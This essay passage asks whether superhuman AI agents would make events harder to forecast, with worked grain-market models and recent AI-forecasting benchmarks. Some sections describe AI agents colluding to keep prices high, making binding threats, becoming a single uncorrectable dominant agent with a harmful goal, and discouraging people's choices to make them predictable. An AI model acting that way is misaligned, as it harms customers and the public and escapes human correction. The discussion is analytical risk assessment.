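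Unlike the three governments in the grain market, which each believed they were acting alone, superhuman agents would probably discover one another quickly. But agents that know about each other and agree on a goal can still choose incompatible ways of reaching it. *Multi-Agent Risks* calls this miscoordination.

Suppose two agents can each send one convoy of food, and both want two flooded towns to get food. If each agent picks a town at random, both towns get food half the time, so nobody can forecast whether the relief effort will succeed. If the agents are identical copies with the same information and no randomness, they pick the same town every time. The outcome is then predictable, but one town never gets food. In both cases, a single message from one agent claiming the northern town is enough for the other to supply the southern one.

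Coordination is easy only when messages arrive in time and the agents trust them. If they do, agents with one goal can act almost like a single agent, and the argument from chess applies to the group. The claim about several agents is weakest in this case. Forecasters would still have to account for the agents' measurement errors and any doubt about the shared goal.

### Agents with different benign goals

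Now suppose that one agent wants the price of grain at its usual level, for the sake of consumers, and another wants it 10 units higher, for the sake of farmers. Each pushes the price towards its own target. Large pushes are costly, so each agent minimises the squared distance from its target plus a tenth of the square of its own push. If y is the price relative to its usual level, the best pushes are −10y for the first agent and 10(10 − y) for the second. The price settles where

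y = −10y + 10(10 − y)

which gives y = 4.76.

A forecaster who knows all this can predict the price exactly while both agents are working. But the first agent is pushing the price down by 47.6 while the second pushes it up by 52.4, so if either one fails without warning, the price jumps by about 50 before the other can react. If each agent has a 1 percent chance of failing in each period, the forecast error variance is about 50. If the agents had instead agreed on a price of 5 and each pushed it up by 2.5, the same chance of failure would give an error variance of 0.12.

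When the agents have different goals, their relative strength also matters. If pushing costs the second agent four times as much, the price settles at 1.85 instead of 4.76. If the agents shared a target, the forecaster would not need to know which was stronger.

These agents have a strong reason to negotiate, since an agreement would save both of them a great deal of effort. People often fail to reach such agreements because each side hides how much it would accept. Whether superhuman agents would do better is conjecture. Even if they did reach an agreement, it would help outside forecasters only if they could find out its terms.

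### Rivals

The theoretical case for unpredictability is strongest between true rivals, as in matching pennies. AI Impacts suggests that markets are similar and calls them "anti-inductive" because traders have an incentive to find patterns and act on them, which tends to make the patterns disappear.

Rivals need not be malicious. *Multi-Agent Risks* points out that even AI agents serving their owners faithfully can come into conflict, because the owners' interests differ. In the terms used for the grain market, such agents have benign intent towards some forecasters but not others.

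The same paper treats collusion as a separate kind of failure, in which agents cooperate where people wanted them to compete. Two pricing agents that quietly kept prices high might produce steadier and more predictable prices than honest competition would, but customers would pay more. Predictability is therefore not a reliable sign that a group of agents is behaving well.

### Announcements, commitments and inspection

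Announcing an action in advance fully restored the grain merchants' accuracy, but a superhuman agent's announcement might be harder to use. Its plan could contain millions of steps that nobody has time to read, and the steps would change whenever circumstances did. The visitor on her way to the airport learns more from the destination than from a list of turns. Agents could announce their goals and the limits on what they will do, and give details only to the people each action affects. Rival agents would still have reason to keep their plans secret.

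A commitment goes further by making it impossible for an agent to break its word, or very damaging to the agent if it does. *Multi-Agent Risks* suggests that AI systems could be better at this than people. For example, an AI that has received confidential information might commit to erasing it, whereas a person cannot choose to forget. Two rivals could also bind themselves at the same time, so neither loses by going first.

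The same ability makes threats more credible. Ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, works better if the attacker can guarantee to unlock them afterwards. A binding commitment also prevents an agent from changing course if it has misjudged the situation. An agent committed to an untested threat is hard to forecast for much the same reason as the government that sold grain above a threshold, since a small change in circumstances can trigger a very large response.

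Agents might also inspect one another's code, which would have corrected the three governments' false beliefs. But reading a complex program does not always reveal what it will do, and running it can take as much work as the original computation. If two agents each simulate the other before acting, neither can finish until one stops simulating and chooses. Inspection also favours an agent that sees more of its rivals' code than it reveals of its own. People would benefit only if the agents published their findings in a form people could understand. Without publication, inspection might mainly make collusion easier.

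### Dividing the work

Several agents could each take charge of a different outcome, so that no two correct the same deviation. One might manage the price of grain and another the price of fuel. This works if no agent's actions affect another's outcome too strongly.

Suppose each agent fully cancels the deviation it sees, but every unit of correction also moves the other agent's outcome by r units in the same direction. A deviation of x in the grain price then causes a deviation of −rx in the fuel price one period later, and correcting that causes a deviation of r²x in the grain price the period after. If r is 0.5, the disturbance halves every period. If r is 1.2, it grows by a fifth every period, even though neither agent has worked on the other's task. Grain and fuel prices affect each other through transport and farming costs, so a negotiated division of tasks would need rules for these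 side effects.

Regulators could also limit how many agents operate in one market, or charge more for access when the market is crowded, as some cities charge drivers to use busy roads. *Multi-Agent Risks* proposes both and describes early work on learning rules that keep certain quantities constant, which makes the agents' behaviour more regular. Researchers have mostly tested such ideas on small, abstract games with simple learners.

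### One dominant agent

A single agent that no other could resist would meet two of the conditions of the argument from chess. People would no longer have to forecast a contest between equals, but they would still have to know the agent's goal, and it might still act in secret for reasons they could not follow.

If a single dominant agent had the wrong goal, nobody could correct it. Suppose each agent independently has a 5 percent chance of having a harmful goal. The chance of disaster is then 5 percent with one dominant agent, while with ten equally powerful agents there is a 40 percent chance that at least one has a harmful goal. If a single bad agent can do irreparable damage, ten agents are much more dangerous than one. If the others can contain it, so that disaster requires a majority of bad agents, the risk falls to about 3 in a million.

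That last figure depends on the agents' faults being independent. If all ten came from the same developer and shared one training method, a single mistake could affect them all and raise the risk back to 5 percent. Several agents are therefore safer than one only if they differ enough and defending is not much harder than attacking. When both conditions hold, people can also learn from the first failures and build better agents later.

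It is unclear whether any agent could become dominant. Suppose two agents improve at the same exponential rate and one is three months ahead. The leader is about 1.4 times as capable as its rival if capability doubles every six months, and 64 times as capable if it doubles every half month. In the slower case, the leader has no decisive advantage, and people would have to forecast a race between near equals. The period before one agent won could therefore be harder to predict than the present or the world after that agent won.

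### AI systems as forecasters

People may not need to understand the agents' reasons if they can consult an AI that forecasts well. A passenger can act on an accurate arrival time without knowing how the navigation software produced it.

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. ForecastBench, a public test, scores probabilities by their squared error, which is nearly the same as forecast error variance. A system from the company Cassi AI became the first to rank above the superforecasters on questions taken from prediction markets. The institute's earlier *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* had extrapolated that overall parity would come in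 November 2026.

In *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting*, Warren Hatch points out two weaknesses in the comparison. The superforecasters made their predictions in 2024, and they answered entirely different questions from the newer systems. Hatch works for Good Judgment, which has a commercial interest in human forecasting, but the institute acknowledges the problem and plans a new round with superforecasters.

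On the market questions, the AI systems can also see the market's price. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* reports that forecasts by an older model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it saw. *The Copier Line* finds that no entry on ForecastBench demonstrably beats the market prices after correcting for the number of entries tested. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest, with p-values of 0.004 and 0.017, which would count as evidence if the analysis had tested only those two.

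Contests in which people and AIs answer the same questions, such as the seasonal cup on the forecasting site Metaculus, avoid the first weakness. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports that people took the first two places in the spring 2026 cup and an AI came third. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that AIs took first, second and fifth place in the summer cup, which ended on 5 September. A lone developer in Texas had spent less than 150 hours on the winning system.

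Metaculus also compares a team of the ten best AI systems with a team of ten professional forecasters. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports the AI team's average score per question relative to the professionals.

| Season | AI team's score relative to the professionals |
|---|---|
| July to September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October to December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January to March 2025 | −17.7 |
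| April to June 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The summer gap is far too small to distinguish from chance (p = 0.935). Professionals still took the top four places when Wilson ranked people and AI systems individually. Hatch adds that Metaculus professionals are not the same group as Good Judgment's superforecasters. Even so, the evidence has persuaded some doubters. In 2025, the forecaster Robert de Neufville wrote that language models could not compete with the best people on social and political questions. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026), he says he now considers AI systems close to human performance, though he has since begun working with a company that builds them.

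Accurate forecasts are also becoming cheap. According to Hindustan Times, a forecast from human superforecasters can take a week and cost more than $10,000, while one AI company produces one in ten minutes for a few dollars. If AI agents did make events harder to follow, many more people could afford forecasts to help them.

How much forecasting could help these agents depends on how much of the future anyone can foresee. Using rough analogies with chess and past advances in forecasting, an Astral Codex Ten essay estimates that when a market of skilled people gives an event a 50 percent chance and the event then happens, the best possible AI would on average have given it 54 to 62 percent. For a forecaster whose probabilities match how often events occur, this would reduce the error variance from 0.25 to between 0.23 and 0.19. The essay treats its figures as guesses, but they suggest that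 most of the uncertainty about close questions would remain even with excellent AI forecasters.

These tests also took place in a world that no superhuman agent was steering. The closest thing to a test of predicting an intervener is a Financial Times comparison, described in *Not So Fast*, in which an AI system predicted the Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions. The system did as well as the market, and it relied heavily on market prices for at least one decision. Forecasting a superhuman agent could be much harder. A forecasting AI that is no more capable than the agent may be unable to foresee the agent's moves, and an agent that can read the published forecast can respond to it. People would also need some assurance that the forecasting AI had no stake in the outcome.

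### Restraint for the sake of legibility

A benign agent might limit how much it steers the world so that people can still understand and predict it. Benign intent does not require this, but an agent that cared more broadly about people's welfare would have a reason to do it, because people plan their lives around forecasts.

In the grain market example, suppose the government minimises the price's volatility plus λ times the error variance of merchants who know its rule. Its best gain is then 9/(13 + 4λ), which falls as λ rises.

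| Weight on the merchants' forecasts (λ) | Gain | Volatility | Merchants' error variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.69 | 3.77 | 2.92 |
| 1 | 0.53 | 4.11 | 2.12 |
| 3 | 0.36 | 5.20 | 1.52 |
| No intervention | 0 | 10 | 1 |

Giving equal weight to the merchants' forecasts raises volatility by only 0.34 and lowers their error variance by 0.80. Each further reduction of the same size raises volatility by more than the last, and removing all the added error means giving up the intervention. Announcing each action would also bring error variance to 1 while keeping volatility at 3.77, so restraint makes sense mainly where an announcement would not work, perhaps because people could not understand it or because the agent was unsure of the effect.

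For some goals, restraint could sacrifice too much. An agent that could stop an epidemic only with measures it couldn't explain would have to let people die to keep the world understandable. Most people would probably prefer that it act, at least if they had reason to trust it. An agent could instead limit its restraint to certain areas, acting freely in emergencies but leaving ordinary prices, jobs and elections alone.

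Restraint is harder to sustain when there are several agents. An agent that holds back loses influence to one that does not, and if their goals differ, the outcome may move away from what the restrained agent wants. Each agent might accept limits that applied to all of them but refuse to adopt them alone. Such limits would need the kind of verifiable commitment described above.

An agent that valued predictability too highly could also pursue it in the wrong way. Explaining itself could make people's forecasts more accurate, but so could discouraging people from changing jobs, starting firms or voting in unexpected ways.
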